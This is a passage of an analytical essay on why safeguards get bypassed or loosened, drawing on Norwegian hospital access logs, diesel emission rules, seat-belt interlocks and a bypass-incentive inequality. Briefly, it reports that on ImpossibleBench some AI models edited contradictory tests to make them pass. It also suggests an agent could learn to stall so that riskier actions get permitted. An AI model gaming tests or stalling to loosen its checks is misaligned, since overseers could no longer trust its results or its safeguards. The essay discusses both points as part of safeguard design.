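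Norwegian hospitals have two such exceptions to their access rules. One lets employees grant themselves access for ordinary needs that the rules didn't foresee, and the other is for emergencies. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) found from access logs that staff used both too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. The logs were also too big to audit for misuse, and many of the recorded reasons were uninformative.

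Later works give figures that apparently come from the same research but don't quite agree. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* reports that 12,298 employees, about 45% of users, opened roughly half of 100,000 patient records by authorising themselves. Hystad (2014), in *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, a master's thesis on access control, reports 54,096 uses of self-granted access, or 17% of all record views, and 67 uses of emergency access, or 0.07%, in one month at eight hospitals. These percentages can't refer to the same total, because the first implies about 318,000 views and the second about 96,000. Most likely, 54,096 and 67 are counts of patients, out of nearly 100,000, and only the 17% is a share of views. In that case, staff used self-granted access for more than half of the patients whose records they opened.

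Hystad also extracted newer data from Sørlandet Hospital in southern Norway. In August and September 2013, employees granted themselves access 33,397 times, or about 550 times a day, and used emergency access 180 times.

The Norwegian guidance *Fact sheet 14 Access control* requires hospitals to follow up every emergency access as a departure from normal procedure. At five minutes each, the 180 cases would take 15 hours to review, and the 33,397 others would take nearly 2,800 hours. Hystad found that nobody reviewed the logs systematically. Hospitals mostly made spot checks, or looked into an access when a patient asked or was well known.

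Software could narrow the search. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011) mentions a US health system that logged over four million accesses in one week. It proposes automatically finding an explanation for each access, such as an appointment, so that people review only the unexplained ones. In a pilot in Oslo, software analysed about 7.3 million accesses and gave 150 a high suspicion score, and the hospital referred 29 of those to managers. But in two Norwegian surveys, 13.6% and 17.6% of users said they had read confidential information without a professional reason, so the software may have missed many improper accesses.

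The recorded reasons were also unreliable. In an earlier project at Rikshospitalet, a hospital in Oslo, a third of the employees who most often granted themselves access did not consciously choose a reason from the list. At Sørlandet the list had no "other" option, so anyone whose reason was missing had to enter a false one.

This exit prevented task deadlocks. None of the main complaints from Hystad's panel of clinicians was that the rules kept them from treating a patient. Yet staff found the constant exceptions cumbersome, and the hospital responded by giving them wider default access than it had planned, so the access check remained but restricted less. The wider access may have been partly justified, since many of the recorded reasons for exceptions were routine, such as answering a question from a patient or another clinician. Røstad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare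 Information Systems* (2009), recommends matching access rules to the way care proceeds, which would make many exceptions unnecessary.

*An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) proposes a narrower override that opens only the records relevant to the emergency, and only for a limited time. By contrast, Henry (2025) reports in *Myth or fact?* that some American organisations require break-the-glass access for all patients, although it can be used to protect employees' own records from curious colleagues. If staff must give a reason to open any record, unusual access becomes harder to notice.

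### When every action is harmful

Guaranteeing at least one permitted action seems dangerous when every action does harm. Preventing harm would then require blocking every action, but a deadlock-free mechanism must permit at least one, so it has to permit a harmful one. The shield with a relative threshold, for example, permits an action with a 30% risk of an accident if nothing safer exists.

One reply is to count a safe stop as the permitted action. This works for a press or a booking agent, because idling harms neither the machine nor the traveller's money. It fails when stopping takes too long. A car travelling at 30 metres a second that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs five seconds and 75 metres to stop, so it will hit a fallen tree 40 metres ahead unless it can swerve. An aircraft cannot stop in the air. Its nearest equivalent is landing, which requires a long series of actions,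 and the mechanism has to permit each of them.

In a moving system, however, blocking every command doesn't prevent the harm either, because the aircraft continues on its course. This weakens the objection. Designers can do more by keeping the system out of states where no action is permitted, as the shield did when it stopped the drone from flying where a headwind could trap it.

Another option is to hand the decision to a person, which helps if that person has information the mechanism lacks and has time to act. In Tempe, the operator of Uber's car had about a second and braked only after the impact. Even with more time, a person with the same bad choices may do no better than the mechanism.

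The objection is much stronger if the permitted action has to advance the task. Every action that helps someone build a biological weapon is harmful, so the right response leaves that person in a task deadlock. A mechanism that always offered a useful next step would help this person too. The guarantee can therefore cover only legitimate tasks, and a mechanism that can't tell whether a task is legitimate should offer the option to stop or a referral to someone who can tell.

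### Can people gain by creating pressure?

If bypasses reliably lead institutions to loosen a safeguard, people may bypass it to get it loosened. The clearest example is the shield that permits riskier actions when an agent stops making progress, since an agent could learn to stall to get those actions permitted.

The American rules on diesel engines show how institutions can reward a bypass afterwards. The EPA relaxed the power limits in August 2025. Land Line reports that in January 2026 the Justice Department stopped seeking criminal charges for tampering with emissions equipment, though civil penalties remained. In March the EPA announced in *Trump Administration Announces Latest Action to Address Diesel Exhaust Fluid (DEF) System* (2026) that it had dropped the sensor requirement. Clean Trucking's *EPA strikes DEF sensor requirement, seeks to end derates over fluid quality* also describes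 a bill in Congress that would retroactively protect people prosecuted for tampering. Owners who obeyed the rules and lost working days would get nothing comparable.

None of this shows that anyone tampered with an engine to change the law. Owners had a more immediate reason to tamper, to get the machine working. The government was also loosening other truck emission rules at the time.

An individual also has almost no strategic motive to tamper. Suppose a rule change would save each of 100,000 owners 100 hours, and one owner's tampering makes the change more likely by one in 100,000. That owner's expected strategic gain is 3.6 seconds. But if an organised group can make the change 10% more likely, the expected gain is ten hours per member. The danger comes mainly from organised groups and from a single agent that meets the same mechanism repeatedly.

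An institution can reduce the danger by responding to measured false blocks instead of the number of bypasses. According to its timeline of the diesel changes, EPA demanded failure data from major manufacturers and based the March decision on preliminary findings (EPA, 2026). By contrast, a retroactive pardon rewards the bypass whether or not the block was false.

### Tamper resistance or redesign?

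The opposing policy is to keep the rule and make bypasses harder, more visible or more heavily punished. Nuclear locks are some evidence that this can work when a government will accept almost any expense or difficulty to achieve it.

The more often an everyday safeguard blocks, the more tamper-resistant it has to be to remove the incentive to bypass it. The technician in the earlier example gains 50 minutes a month from a bypass, after allowing for the risk. That adds up to 30 hours over three years in the job, so with tamper resistance alone, the designer would have to make the bypass take more than 30 hours. The two-minute approval removes the incentive without any change to the lock. If false blocks came only once a year, the technician would lose an average of one minute a month to them, which is less than the expected penalty, and the designer would need neither measure.

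No study seems to have randomly assigned workplaces to tamper resistance or redesign. The closest comparison is ImpossibleBench, the coding benchmark with contradictory tests. Making the tests read-only helped most with models that edited them, while letting agents flag the problem and stop helped most with OpenAI's models. A designer would probably want both.

Evidence from cars is mixed. The 1974 seat belt interlock was partly meant to resist tampering, but nearly half of drivers bypassed it. Punishment seems to have worked better, since belt use rose sharply as states passed laws requiring belts. Those laws also didn't stop drivers from warming up the engine unbelted.

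Enforcement can also deter people from using an exit when they should. Hystad cites a survey in which 5.1% of respondents had at least once avoided reading information they needed because the log would record it. In another survey, 14.7% agreed at least partly that logging had stopped them from reading information they needed. A hospital that punished questionable access more severely might protect privacy but give some patients worse care.

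### A more exact claim

The decision model can now include the quality of the exit. Let n be the number of blocks a month that get in the way of what a person wants to do, and k′ the cost of each one when the person uses the best exit. As before, s is the expected monthly penalty, d the perceived danger per month, E the effort of the bypass and T the number of months over which it pays off. A person has no incentive to bypass the safeguard as long as

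nk′ ≤ s + d + E/T.

A safeguard is likely to stay in use if this condition holds for the people able to bypass or remove it. An always available action helps by reducing k′, but rare blocks, a difficult bypass or a visible one can also keep the safeguard in use. A safeguard that stays in use keeps protecting people only if its exit lets through few dangerous actions.

| Safeguard | How often it blocks wanted actions | Cost with the best exit | Ease and visibility of bypass | Result |
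|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift doors, for passengers | Rarely | Stairs or another lift | Hard to reach | Lasted |
| Nuclear locks | Almost never in peacetime | Possibly extreme in war | Very hard, and can disable the weapon | Lasted |
| Norwegian patient records | About 550 times a day at one hospital | A short form | Logged but seldom reviewed | Default access widened |
| Diesel engine limits | Unknown, but enough for a recall | Up to days of lost work | Illegal | Rules loosened |
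| 1974 seat-belt interlock | At most starts, for drivers who disliked belts | Seconds, plus discomfort | Easy and hard to see | Banned as a requirement |

The last row shows why n must include correct blocks as well as false ones. Most of that interlock's blocks were correct, but drivers who found the belt uncomfortable resented them as much as the false ones.

The condition is much harder to meet when one person decides for many. Suppose a check takes each of 1,000 employees one minute a month. Removing it would take two hours and carry a monthly penalty equivalent to six minutes, and the benefit would last a year. Ignoring the danger, the right-hand side is 6 + 120/12 = 16 minutes. An employee who would save one minute a month has no reason to remove the check, but an administrator who could remove it for everyone would save 1,000. An institution can therefore have reason to dismantle a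 safeguard even when the burden on each person is too small for any of them to act.
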